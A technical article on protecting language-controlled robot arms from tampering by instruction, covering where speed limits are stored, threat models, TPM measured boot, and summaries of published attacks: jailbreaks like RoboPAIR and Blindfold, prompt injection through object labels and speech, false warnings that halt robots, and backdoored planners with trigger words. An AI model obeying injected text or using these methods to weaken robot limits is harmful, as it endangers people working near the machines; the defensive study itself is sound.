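# Attesting the configuration of language-controlled robots against tampering by instruction

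## How a language-controlled robot is built and where its safety limits are kept

A language-controlled robot accepts commands in ordinary speech or writing. A large language model breaks each request into steps, and other software turns those steps into motion. Researchers have put such interfaces on real hardware. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, lists a bridge that lets a model fly drones through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software tools. It also lists a voice assistant that controls a six-jointed arm from a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card.

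Like other robots, language-controlled robots depend on stored values for speed, force and reach. A setpoint is a stored value that a controller holds to or must not exceed, and it is safety-relevant if changing it can hurt someone. A robot has configuration integrity when its stored settings are the ones an authorized person approved. Language control gives an adversary a new way to attack configuration integrity, called tampering by instruction, which means using natural language that reaches the model to change a robot's settings or get round their purpose. One method is prompt injection, which places instructions in text, images, sound or data that the model reads.

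Attestation is an older idea from computer security, in which a device produces signed evidence of its software and settings and another machine checks that evidence against the expected values. How much this helps against tampering by instruction depends largely on where in the robot the safety limits are kept. A limit can be kept in any of five places, and the model's input can reach some of them much more easily than others.

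One example is a robot arm at a packing bench, with an operator who talks to it. The arm may move its tool at up to 1,000 mm/s when nobody is close, but the limit drops to 250 mm/s when a person comes near.

### From a request to the motors

When the operator asks the arm to fetch the next tray, the request goes first to the planner, the language model that turns it into steps or tool calls. The planner often runs outside the robot. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes a mobile robot whose model was an external service. Each call included a camera image, a map from a laser distance sensor (LiDAR), the operator's instruction and the result of the previous step.

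A translation module then converts the planner's output into API calls (fixed-format requests to another program), Python scripts or basic motor commands, according to *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, a survey of attacks and defences (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026). This layer determines what the planner can request. Zhang and colleagues allowed only three commands: Move, with a distance in millimetres; Turn, with an angle; and Stop. None of them takes a speed, so a planner limited to them cannot directly request faster motion, whatever text it receives. A planner that writes Python may be able to request far more.

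Some designs use several models here. In *ALRM* (2026), a system for robot arms, a planner agent issues subtasks and an executor agent converts them into actions, which an API server runs in simulation or on a real arm. The executor then summarises the outcome for the planner, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete or the system reaches its step limit. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) uses MoveIt2, a conventional motion-planning package, for the last step. MoveIt2 computes the path and enforces joint limits without a language model.

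The next layer down is the motion controller, the computer that turns a path into commands for each joint many times a second. The safety controller sits beside it and is a separate, certified part of the robot that enforces limits and stops the machine regardless of the planner's commands. The motors come next. Sensors send the outcome back to the planner, so anything in the camera's view becomes part of the planner's input.

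The tray request reaches the motion controller as positions and speeds, with no words left in it. The safety controller works on measurements and electrical signals and has no language input, so nobody can influence it directly with spoken or written instructions.

### What the safety controller enforces

Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms that work beside people, publishes a *Safety Functions Table* for its safety controller. The table includes limits on the position and speed of each joint, the position and orientation of the tool, and on speed, force, momentum, power, stopping time and stopping distance. Each function meets Performance Level d, Category 3 of ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related parts of machine controls. Category 3 roughly means that a single fault must not disable the function. The company puts the probability of a dangerous failure below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷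 per hour for each function, or less than one failure in 600 years of continuous running.

For speed, the controller monitors the tool and the elbow. The sections of arm between those points cannot move faster than the points themselves, so this covers the whole arm. The controller initiates a stop to keep the arm from exceeding the limit, with a stated tolerance of 50 mm/s, which is a fifth of the limit at the packing bench. If the arm does exceed a limit, or the controller detects a fault in a safety function, the robot goes to its safe state: a stop with removal of drive power. In a category 0 stop the power goes at once, and in a category 1 stop the arm brakes first. (A light curtain or similar device triggers a milder category 2 stop, in which the arm halts but the motors keep their power.)

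The safety rating of the arm's force limit covers stopping the arm but not releasing a person it has pinned. When the arm presses too hard, the safety controller stops it, and the arm then backs off to where it was before the force exceeded the limit. Universal Robots notes that the standard controller performs this retreat and that it is not part of the safety function.

The drop from 1,000 to 250 mm/s corresponds to a switch from the Normal to the Reduced configuration in Universal Robots' *Robot Limits*. Reduced activates when the tool crosses a plane defined by the installer or when an external input triggers it. At the packing bench, this input comes from a laser scanner that monitors the floor. The reduced settings take effect within 500 milliseconds of the signal, during which a tool at full speed could travel up to half a metre.

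So the 250 mm/s limit protects a person only if it is set correctly in the Reduced set and something dependable switches that set on. If the installer had left out the scanner and relied on the planner to spot people on camera and slow down, the safety controller would still enforce 1,000 mm/s, as configured, even with people nearby. The lower limit would exist only in the planner's instructions.

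Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* states that the safety system does not protect or monitor the end effector, the gripper or tool at the end of the arm. An arm can therefore carry a blade past someone's hand at 240 mm/s without exceeding its speed limit. The same page warns that settings other than the ones the risk assessment calls for can leave hazards in place. A safety controller enforces its configured limits even when they are wrong, so it matters who can set them.

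### Five places for one number

The easiest place to put a limit is the prompt, the text that developers set in front of every request. Zhang and colleagues put a "security prefix" there, a block of restrictions. An operator normally cannot edit this text, but the operator's words and the camera image arrive in the same input, and the model bases its answer on all of it. An outsider can therefore weaken a limit in the prompt without write access to it.

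In addition to the prefix, Zhang and colleagues put a check in ordinary code between the model and the wheels. For a move of length *d*, the program takes the LiDAR distance *l*(θ) in every direction θ within a set angle of the robot's heading, and accepts the move only if *l*(θ) − |*d*| is at least a fixed margin in all of them. With an obstacle 900 mm ahead and a margin of 300 mm, the program rejects a 700 mm move because only 200 mm would remain. The wording of an instruction cannot change this calculation, but someone who can edit the code can change the margin.

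A policy file keeps the rules separate from both the prompt and the program, and a checker compares each plan with the file. The nearest published example is probably the Task Safety Contract in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), a formal specification that constrains an authorized task from before execution begins. The contract is part of SafeGate, a gate that draws on two ISO safety standards and was evaluated on 230 benchmark tasks. Anyone or anything with write permission on the computer, such as a developer, an administrator or an update program, can normally change a policy file. The planner can too, if somebody has given it a tool that edits files there.

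Many laboratory systems store the safety limit as a software parameter. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) uses language models to direct two Universal Robots arms that take apart electric-car batteries, with velocity capped at 20% of maximum. A single program holds the cap, plans the motion, streams it to the arms and runs the safety checks. The developers combined these jobs to avoid delays and synchronisation problems, but as a result, anyone who gains control of that program controls both the cap and the checks. In normal use, engineers log in to the machine to set such values and write the scripts that start the program.

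The motion controller has its own speed setting, which a robot programmer can change from the teach pendant (the handheld control panel) or within a robot program. In *Limit Maximum Speed*, a thread on the user forum of the robot maker ABB, a contributor explains that an input signal can switch on a speed limit, by default 250 mm/s, but that such inputs are not safety-rated. To be safe, a plant also needs SafeMove, ABB's safety option, to monitor that the arm slows down. The same 250 mm/s limit can therefore be set in both the motion controller and the safety controller, but only the safety controller is certified to enforce it. Commands may also arrive over a network, and according to Universal Robots' *Cybersecurity Hardening Guidelines*, some communication interfaces cannot authenticate who is on the other end.

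The safety controller is the hardest of the five to write to. Universal Robots' *Unlock Safety Settings* describes a password that a person enters on the robot's screen, and its *Preparing the Robot Safety Settings* adds that new values require an "apply and restart". According to Universal Robots' *Cybersecurity Threat Assessment*, the safety password is independent of the administrator and operating-mode passwords, and the robot logs security-relevant configuration changes. This is decent protection, as long as the installer has replaced the factory password, which Universal Robots prints in the manual. A few limits, such as the maximum torque of each joint, are set at the factory and can't be changed even with the safety password.

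Even here, the limit exists in more than one copy. *Safety Checksum*, a thread on Universal Robots' forum, distinguishes the safety settings in an installation file, the currently applied settings in a second file, and the values that the safety control board has loaded. The post warns about cases where the second file and the board differ. Evidence about a file on the robot's computer therefore does not fully establish the limit that the board enforces.

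### Faults and adversaries

Engineers use "functional safety" for protection against faults and mishaps, and "security" for protection against adversaries. The failure rate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour is a functional safety figure. It covers parts that fail by chance, but not what someone might do after reading the factory password in the manual. Universal Robots therefore leaves the installer to carry out a separate cybersecurity threat assessment for each application.

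A security flaw in a robot can put people at risk of injury. Universal Robots issued a safety notice about robots on which some network services kept running although the screen showed them as disabled. The flaw endangered an operator only if a user had opened network ports that are closed by default, the services failed to reject remote commands, and an outsider connected and made the robot move while it was in manual mode with the operator within reach. Universal Robots called this unlikely, had no reports of it happening, and fixed the flaw in a software update.

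Security and safety can also call for different responses. The University of York's *Impact of security on safety*, guidance for people who work with collaborative robots, tells users who suspect a computer virus to stop using the robot and unplug it from the network, but not to turn it off. A safety engineer's instinct is to cut the power. An arm like the one at the packing bench allows both, because its safe state removes power from the motors and can leave the computer running.

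### Preventing a change and detecting one

A password on the safety menu prevents anyone without it from changing the safety settings. An engineer can detect a change by recording a short code computed from the settings and comparing it every morning. This works even if the password has leaked, but only if someone does the check, and it can't protect a person whom the arm strikes before then. A TPM, a security component that stores measurements of what a computer starts, also helps detect changes. It can hold the record of an altered file without stopping that file from running.

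A simple checksum protects a speed limit against accidental changes but not deliberate ones. Suppose the checksum multiplies the first digit of the limit by 1, the second by 2 and the third by 3, then adds the results. A limit of 250 gives 2 + 10 + 0 = 12. If a typo changes it to 260, the sum becomes 14 and the comparison catches the error. But 901 also gives 9 + 0 + 3 = 12, so an adversary who knows the rule can more than triple the speed limit without changing the checksum.

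An engineer can use a cryptographic hash function to detect changes to a robot's approved settings. The function turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one digit in the file gives an entirely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same one. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash. The engineer stores the hash of the approved settings and compares it with the hash of the current file. The stored hash must be kept somewhere safe, because an adversary who can replace both it and the file can avoid detection.

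Digital signatures deal with that problem. The safety engineer holds a private key, and the robot's computer holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. The engineer signs the line "reduced speed 250 mm/s". If somebody changes it to 900, the check fails, and without the private key that person cannot produce a signature that passes. A controller that refuses settings without a valid signature prevents the change from taking effect, while one that loads them and raises an alarm only detects it. An outdated setting can still pass the check, such as a 400 mm/s limit that the engineer signed before someone moved the bench closer.

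Relying on signatures calls for more caution at the end of 2026 than it did a year earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies do not name the weak schemes, but they see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, are unaffected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the US government's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, which underlie many signatures in use, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. This is one cryptography engineer's interpretation and has not been officially confirmed.

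The NSA (2026), the US agency responsible for protecting national security systems, warned that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust (the built-in keys and code on which all later checks rest) may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. A robot arm whose signature scheme is built into a chip may need a new chip to change that scheme.

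## How instructions can change a robot's limits or get round them

An adversary can use instructions to get a stored limit changed, or to cause the harm that the limit should have prevented while leaving every stored limit unchanged. The first kind of attack leaves far more evidence for attestation to check, because it changes a file.

### Four cases at the packing bench

Suppose the installer of the packing arm saved money on the laser scanner and put the 250 mm/s limit in a policy file. The planner looks for people in the camera image, and when it finds someone, a small program reads the limit from the file and slows the arm. The developer has also given the planner a tool for editing the file, so that the operator can ask for a new tray size without calling an engineer. In case 1, an adversary gets the planner to use this tool to raise the limit from 250 to 900 mm/s. The instruction could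 come from the operator, a visitor near the microphone or a printed label in the camera's view. The new limit survives a restart and applies to everyone who works at the bench afterwards. The safety controller still holds the arm to 1,000 mm/s, but this gives little protection to someone relying on the 250 mm/s limit.

In case 2, the 250 mm/s limit appears only in the prompt, as an instruction to the planner to slow down near people. The adversary tells the planner that the rule does not apply today, and the planner outputs a full-speed command with somebody's arm in the way. The prompt still contains the number 250 and its hash still matches the approved version, but the adversary's words had more influence on the planner's output. This effect normally ends with the conversation, unless the system saves notes from it and feeds them into the next one.

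Every limit holds in case 3. The scanner is back and the safety controller slows the arm correctly, but the arm packs a bottle of drain cleaner into a box of fruit juice at 240 mm/s. Alternatively, the arm stops because of a false alarm, and the trays pile up. The case belongs here because the adversary has got the robot to do damage that its limits do not cover, although calling this tampering stretches the word a little, since no setting has changed.

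Case 4, included for contrast, involves no persuasion. An intruder steals an engineer's password or breaks in over the network, then edits the policy file, the program that reads it or the firmware (the software built into the arm's controllers). The edited policy file may match the one from case 1 byte for byte, but in case 1 the planner made the change with a permission the developer had given it, so the access records look normal.

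An adversary can get a model to cooperate through a jailbreak or prompt injection. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse, and it usually comes from the person giving the orders. Prompt injection more often comes from an outsider, through a label or web page that the model reads while working for someone else. (Some researchers call hostile orders from the user "direct prompt injection".) Prompt injection works because nothing in the model's input reliably shows which parts have authority. Either method can lead to cases 1, 2 and 3.

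### Where hostile words can enter

A threat model systematically sets out who might attack a system, through which openings and why. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, April 2026) presents one for a wheeled robot that takes orders through a language model. An edge server, which is a computer on the robot's site, writes the prompts and turns the model's plans into commands. The model runs in a provider's cloud.

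They draw two trust boundaries, lines inside which one party controls the equipment. One encloses the edge server, including its session memory, its library of skills and its stored prompts and policy rules. The other encloses the robot, with its sensors, onboard computer and controller. Everything else counts as outside, including the operator and the cloud model. Data cross a boundary at six places:

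1. between the operator and the edge server;
2. between the edge server and the cloud model;
3. from an external camera to the edge server;
4. between outside data services and either the edge server or the cloud model;
5. over the wireless link between the edge server and the robot;
6. between the robot and its physical surroundings.

At the packing bench, the operator's microphone is part of the first boundary crossing, and a wall camera is part of the third. A policy file would be stored on the edge server, which is behind the first boundary but handles all the incoming text.

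Nagaraja and colleagues consider six classes of adversary, which can combine. Someone on the network may read or alter traffic. An outside service may return poisoned content, and someone may manipulate what a camera sees. A user may give hostile instructions, knowingly or not. A person with prolonged access to the robot may tamper with its sensor hardware. Nagaraja and colleagues also treat the cloud model as an adversary in a sense, since they never assume that its output is safe.

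Researchers used STRIDE, a standard checklist of security threats, to examine the points where data crosses between parts of the system, then traced three attacks from start to finish. In the first, a user gives a hostile instruction. The edge server puts it in the same prompt as the safety rules, the model returns an unsafe plan, and the server passes the plan to the robot as commands. In the second, an adversary places text in view of the external camera. Vision software turns the image into a written description of the scene, and the adversary's text reaches the model as part of it. In the third, the cloud model consults an outside data service while planning and receives a false site rule. The edge server has no record of this exchange because it took place entirely between the model's provider and the service.

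The user's instruction gets through because there is no independent check between the operator's interface and the robot. The only obstacle is the model's own training, which the adversary's text is designed to defeat. The robot in this analysis also has no separate safety controller. Adding one, as at the packing bench, would cap the arm's speed, but the arm could still do the wrong task.

The analysis comes closest to case 1 in a remark about persistence. Hostile text that gets into the session memory or corrupts the stored prompts and policy rules can influence later tasks without further effort by the adversary, so an attack that began as case 2 becomes very similar to case 1.

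This analysis is theoretical. Nagaraja and colleagues cite published attacks for each route but did not run any of them on a robot. Their work helps a designer find weak points but does not show how often an attack would succeed.

### Adversaries who start with privileged access

The threat model leaves out adversaries who can already run programs with an administrator's rights when the attack begins. It also leaves out poisoned training data, tampering with the model before delivery, physical destruction and attacks that need the resources of a state. These exclusions remove most of case 4, but an adversary on the network may still alter a command in transit or gain the ability to run code partway through an attack.

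The exclusion still makes sense for isolating what language can do, because an adversary with an administrator's login doesn't need to manipulate the planner with language. But it is less convincing as a guess about who might attack a factory, and recent AI models have made it even less so.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has them attack simulated networks. According to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. An earlier version of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed it in 3 of 10.

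The institute also tests models on a simulated industrial control system, which is closer to a factory floor than a company network is. By the same account, the newer version of Mythos broke through this system in 3 of 10 attempts, after every earlier model had failed.

Both this skill and access to it are limited. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a security evaluation on real software and hardware, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of those in the top "Elite" category. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that the model refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, which means about one in twelve gets through, and that OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky.

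So the exclusion helps divide up the subject, but a plant should not treat it as a description of its likely attackers. Breaking into a robot's computer and editing a file used to require a skilled person with time to spare. The results on simulated networks suggest that a model can now do much of that work.

### Text, sound and false range readings

Experiments on talking real robots into harm go back to 2024, when *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) introduced an automated jailbreak called RoboPAIR. It was tested on a self-driving model from NVIDIA, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner and a Unitree Go2 robot dog that took spoken orders through GPT-3.5. Its success rate was often 100%, even on the robot dog, where the adversary could only talk to it. Most of the harmful tasks, such as colliding with people, belong to case 3. One had the dog enter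 a keep-out zone, which comes closer to case 2 if the zone existed only in the model's instructions. The models are now obsolete, and the work matters mainly because it showed that a commercial robot could be jailbroken at all.

*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) measured prompt injection with far more repetitions than usual. The test used a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, running on ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots. The robot read the label on an object and passed the text to a language model, which chose where the robot should go. A harmless label sent it to zone A. Dorzhiev then tried three hostile labels meant to divert it to zone B, with 100 runs of each on five models.

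Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3n, which is less than a tenth of its size, went to the wrong zone in every run. In all 100 runs per label, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B ignored the label that openly cancelled the original order and obeyed the two that relied on unusual formatting. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the three labels in 99, 93 and 61 runs. The last figure somewhat understates how susceptible the model is, because 15% of the runs with that label timed out and Dorzhiev counted them as failed attacks. Excluding them gives about 72%.

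Averaged over all models and labels, the attack worked 83.5% of the time. The repetitions make the figure for each label quite reliable, but there were only three labels, and a different three might have given a very different average. Success showed no link with model size, so a plant cannot assume that paying for a larger model will protect it.

Dorzhiev tested spoken instructions only on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 30 runs per text. A speech synthesiser read out the same three kinds of instruction, and a transcription program turned the recordings back into text for the model. Two worked in all 30 runs and the third in 29, with one timeout. The transcription of the third had a word error rate of 92%, but the model still picked out the meaning. Noise on a factory floor may therefore offer less protection than hoped.

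The third channel was range data, again with 30 runs per variant on the same model. The adversary feeds false distances into the robot's internal network, and ordinary software turns them into a written description of the surroundings and puts it in the prompt. In all 90 runs, the robot turned or stopped for obstacles that did not exist. This attack combines case 4 with case 3, because the adversary must first get onto the network. As Dorzhiev points out, anyone with that access could also send commands straight to the wheels. False distances are harder to spot afterwards, though, because the logs show a robot responding sensibly to obstacles, and every command in them did come from the planner. Authenticating the robot's internal messages would block this route. ROS 2 offers such authentication but leaves it off by default.

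The text and sound attacks are clear examples of case 3. The planner could choose only from a short list of actions, and fixed code turned each choice into a velocity, so no label could have made the robot go faster than that code allowed.

Dorzhiev also built a filter to screen incoming text. It stopped all the known attacks and let through all 20 harmless commands in a small trial. Against 19 disguised instructions, repeated 30 times each, it failed in 58 of 570 runs (10.2%). Nearly all the blocking came from simple rules, such as rejecting any message that names two destinations. That rule suits a robot with two zones but would be inconvenient in a warehouse.

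### Harm within the limits

Blindfold is an attack that expresses a harmful goal as a series of ordinary-looking actions (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*). It is the clearest test of case 3 because the researchers ran it on a real arm with the speed limits switched on. The arm was a six-jointed xArm 6 with GPT-4o as its planner. Its safe mode limited velocity, acceleration and joint angles, and further instructions told the model to check requests for danger.

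The team tried 20 harmful instructions, of which 18 got past the safety check and 12 were carried out by the arm. In one run, the arm moved to a toy standing in for a person and clipped its hair with the gripper. The team used safe stand-ins throughout, such as water for a toxic liquid, but the model received descriptions of the dangerous originals. The team also gave the model the exact position of each object, so a robot that had to locate them itself might have failed more often.

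None of these tasks required the arm to break a limit. Safe mode restricts how the arm moves but does not account for what the gripper is holding or where a person's face is. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain the problem more generally in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles. A plan can make sense in words and still be dangerous, because words leave out force, friction and timing. Actions that are safe individually can also be unsafe in combination, and a check on each step, whether by a language model or a speed limit, will miss this.

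The simulator tests were broader, covering 187 harmful instructions and eight models. On every model, more than 80% of Blindfold's attacks got past the safety check, and the robot completed between 60% and 75% of those. With GPT-4o, 27.4% of the plainly worded instructions passed the check, and the robot completed about a quarter of these. Roughly 7% of all plainly worded attempts therefore ended in harm, compared with about 72% with Blindfold.

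Huang, Yang and colleagues then added three existing defences, one at a time. Llama Guard, a model trained to filter harmful text, reduced the share of attacks that passed from 93.2% to 86.1%. A method that steers the planner's choice of words reduced it to 88.7%, and VeriSafe, which checks the planner's output against formal safety rules, reduced it to 76.5%. Checking actions against written rules therefore seems the more promising direction, although most attacks still passed.

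### Stopping a robot with false warnings

Some adversaries may only want the robot to stop working. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, studied attacks that use short spoken safety warnings. In their simulation, the model controlling a home robot received a picture of a room, a transcript from the robot's microphone and a task, then chose one of 25 actions. The adversary could only add a warning of a few words to the transcript. People generally want a robot to halt when somebody shouts a warning, so the model broke no rule by stopping.

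The study tested four models, each with seven versions of the prompt. With a prompt that treated the microphone as trustworthy, the five most effective false warnings stopped the robot in 67.6% of trials on average. Without a false warning, the robot almost never stopped needlessly.

The other prompts told the model to be more careful, and they show how unreliable a rule can be when it exists only in a prompt. One told the model to act only on registered voices. The average rate of stops fell only to 57.8%, and for Qwen3-VL it rose from 84% to 94%. The model receives a transcript, which carries no trace of the speaker's voice, so it could not follow the rule. The weakness is the same as in case 2, although this rule is not a speed limit.

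Telling the model to distrust all audio was better at preventing stops, which fell to 11.7% on average. However, while Qwen3-VL now stopped in only 10% of trials, in another 88% it acknowledged the warning and waited, which also delays the work. Some of that waiting happened without any attack; the false warnings added 31.5 percentage points to the total rate of disruption. More seriously, all four models now responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazard warnings, so this defence makes the robot more dangerous.

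Adding a second, different warning had a much bigger effect than repeating the first. GPT-5-Nano stopped 65% of the time with one warning, 69% with the same warning twice, and 97% with two different warnings. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency, though they have not confirmed this. That inference would be reasonable if the warnings really came from different sources.

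As in case 3, every limit is intact but the robot is out of service. The packing arm would be in a better position than the simulated home robot because its scanner and safety controller protect people regardless of what anyone says. The developer could therefore have the planner ignore shouted warnings at much less risk. The trade-off is worst where only the language model can detect danger. For this reason, Steinberg and Gal recommend protection outside the model, such as hardware interlocks or voice recognition before transcription, but they did not test any.

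### What guardrails catch

A guardrail is a separate program that inspects a robot's instructions, plans or actions and blocks those it considers unsafe. In October, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six guardrails in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, using 300 harmful and 300 safe household tasks in a simulator. They applied five published jailbreaks, including RoboPAIR, to the harmful tasks. With GPT-4o as the planner and no guardrail, 47.7% of the attacks ended in harm. The table gives averages over the five attacks, and its last column compares the time taken on safe tasks with that of an unguarded robot.

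| Guardrail | What it checks | Attacks it never interrupted | Attacks that ended in harm | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | the instruction, as text | 40.0% | 20.1% | 0.96–1.15 |
| EMBGuard | the instruction, as text | 33.1% | 19.7% | 0.96 |
| MADRA | the instruction, debated by several models | 22.1% | 13.4% | 2.67 |
| RoboGuard | the whole plan | 82.1% | 23.9% | 2.77 |
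| AgentSpec | each action, by fixed rules | 80.5% | 35.6% | 1.03 |
| RoboSafe | each action, by rules that a model writes | 7.2% | 5.8% | 4.45 |

RoboSafe seemed the stronger guardrail against harmful instructions, but it also blocked 91% of safe ones. With it, the robot completed only 11% of its safe tasks, compared with 65% without a guardrail. AgentSpec wrongly blocked only 3.4% of safe instructions and added almost no delay, but it did not intervene in four out of five attacks. Fixed rules catch only the dangers that someone thought to write down, so they work well for a speed limit but are much harder to write for everything that can go wrong in a kitchen.

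Wang and colleagues tested Llama Guard and EMBGuard with and without the robot's camera image. Unexpectedly, both missed more attacks when they had the image. When Llama Guard checked the instruction, the share of attacks it never interrupted rose from 40% without the image to 54% with it. This may be because most of the image shows an ordinary room, which makes the request look harmless.

These are all case 3 attacks. The benchmark probably overstates somewhat how well the guardrails work, because its five jailbreaks are all older than Blindfold. On the other hand, GPT-4o is an old planner, and none of the experiments here used a leading model of late 2026. Newer models may refuse more of these requests or carry out the remaining ones more competently. In the experiments by Huang, Yang and colleagues, stronger models did complete more of the harmful tasks once an attack had got through.

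### Tampering with the model beforehand

Some attacks use a spoken or written command but depend on something the adversary did much earlier. In the Binghamton University study *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) put a backdoor in a robot's planner. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

Developers often adapt a general model to a robot by training a small set of extra parameters (adjustable numbers) without changing the main model. In this study, the adversary either supplies the training data for those parameters or has access to the training itself, but cannot tamper with the main model or the robot. The resulting planner behaves normally until a command contains a trigger word, then produces a harmful plan. On seven models, the triggers worked in 97.3% to 100% of tests. Without a trigger, the planners avoided harmful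 actions at least 99.4% of the time, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the problem. The team also demonstrated the attack on a real Universal Robots UR5e arm, using a toy knife and a toy hand.

This attack tampers with the model rather than by instruction. The trigger word would have no special effect on an unaltered planner, and once the backdoor is there, the attacker doesn't need to persuade the planner. Ma and colleagues make the same distinction between jailbreaks, which happen while the robot is running, and poisoning during training. The attack has more in common with case 4, where somebody alters what the robot runs. Comparing the parameters with an approved copy would reveal a later substitution, but not a backdoor that was already in the approved copy.

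### Has anyone changed a stored setpoint?

None of these experiments changed a stored safety setpoint. The researchers looked for harmful movement or stoppages, and gave their planners actions such as moving, picking things up and stopping. None of them describes giving the planner a tool for editing its own limits. Blindfold came closest to a real set of limits but left them unchanged.

Case 1 is therefore untested here. Dorzhiev's robots changed their destination because of a few words on a label, and a planner that does so would probably also call a settings tool in response to similar text. The tool's name alone is unlikely to make the model more careful.

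The damage that could do depends on what the developer lets the planner change. On a Universal Robots arm, changing the safety controller's limits requires a password and a restart, which normally stops a planner from changing them. A policy file or a speed parameter in a control program has no such protection unless somebody adds it, and a developer can expose either to the planner with a single convenient tool.

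## Measured boot and what a TPM records

Changing a policy file changes its hash, but the robot's own computer calculates that hash, so an intruder who controls the computer can make it report any value. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security component with its own memory, makes this much harder. The rest of the computer can reach that memory only through a fixed set of commands. TPMs cost under a dollar, and most servers, laptops and PCs have one, according to the lecture slides *Trust and attestation in 5G/6G networks* (Lioy, 2024).

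In measured boot, each stage of start-up measures the next one before running it. Software on the computer takes these measurements, usually hashes of programs or files, and sends them to the TPM. The TPM records them in a way that later software cannot undo, and it can sign a report of them for another machine to check. The TPM is passive, so it cannot read the disk, inspect a settings file or stop the computer from starting.

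### The extend rule

The TPM stores measurements in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). A typical TPM has 24, according to TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, the documentation of an open-source firmware project. Software cannot write a value of its choice to a PCR. It can only extend the register, using a rule from TCG's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the specification by the industry group that defines TPMs:

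PCR_new = H(PCR_old || digest)

Here H is a hash function, the digest is the new measurement, and || joins the two values end to end. The TPM hashes the joined values and replaces the old value with the result.

For example, a policy file might hold the packing arm's speed limit. The digests here are made up and have four characters, while real SHA-256 digests have 64. The register starts at 0000. The computer first measures the program that reads the file. The program's digest is 7c1e, so the register becomes H(0000 || 7c1e), which is 5b83. The computer then measures the file.

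| Step | File says 250 mm/s | File says 1500 mm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Register before the file | 5b83 | 5b83 |
| Digest of the file | a41f | 09d2 |
| Input to the hash function | 5b83a41f | 5b8309d2 |
| Register after the file | e260 | 31c7 |

Someone who expects e260 and sees 31c7 knows that something differs but cannot tell what from the register alone. The computer therefore keeps an event log, which lists the measurements in order. Anyone can repeat the calculation from the log and compare the result with the register. If an intruder edits the log so that it lists a41f, the calculation gives e260 while the register still holds 31c7, so the edit can be detected.

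The intruder might instead send the approved digest, a41f, to the TPM after the bad one. The TPM then computes H(31c7 || a41f) and gets another value, say d90b. To get back to e260, the intruder would need a digest that turns 31c7 into e260, and nobody can feasibly find one if the hash function is sound. The order of measurements also affects the final value. Osborn and Challener (2013) describe a PCR value as representing one particular sequence of extensions. The register normally returns to its starting value only when the whole computer restarts, which also restarts the measuring.

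The rule protects only what is already in the register. An intruder who controls the measuring program beforehand can make it send a41f while the arm loads 1500 mm/s, and the register will still hold the expected value, e260. Something that ran earlier must therefore measure the measuring program.

### From the first code to the application

At power-on, the processor first runs a fixed piece of code called the core root of trust for measurement, so no earlier code can measure it. TCG defines a root of trust as a component that must always behave as expected because nobody could detect its misbehaviour. Manufacturers typically put this code in read-only memory.

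On a robot computer with PC-style firmware and Linux, start-up then goes roughly like this:

1. The root code measures the main firmware into PCR 0 and starts it.
2. The firmware measures its own settings, such as the boot order, into PCR 1. Drivers on add-in cards go into PCR 2 and their settings into PCR 3.
3. The firmware measures the boot loader, the program that loads the operating system, into PCR 4. The boot loader's settings and the disk's partition table go into PCR 5, and the secure boot keys into PCR 7.
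4. The boot loader measures the Linux kernel and the files that the kernel needs first. These go into PCRs 8 to 15, which belong to the operating system.
5. The kernel starts the robot's own programs, including the one that reads the speed limit.

The ordinary chain of measurements ends before the last step. PCRs 1, 3 and 5 record the computer's settings, not the arm's, so a robot can complete measured boot without its speed limit being measured.

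A PCR is also suitable only for values that stay the same from one start to the next. TianoCore rules out clock readings, fan speeds and boot counts, for example, because they would change the register's value at every start. A speed limit fixed by the installer is suitable, but the limit the arm is currently using is not, because the arm switches between two limits whenever someone walks up to the bench.

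Coverage can also depend on details that an installer could easily overlook. For example, systemd, the software that starts and manages services on many Linux computers, makes its own measurements after the kernel is running. By default, it makes them only if the computer started through a component called systemd-stub.

A TPM has few PCRs, so systemd can also keep extra registers in the TPM's general-purpose memory. Software can delete and recreate these registers, so an adversary could reset one to zero and replay the approved measurements. To prevent this, systemd allows the first write to such a register only during early start-up.

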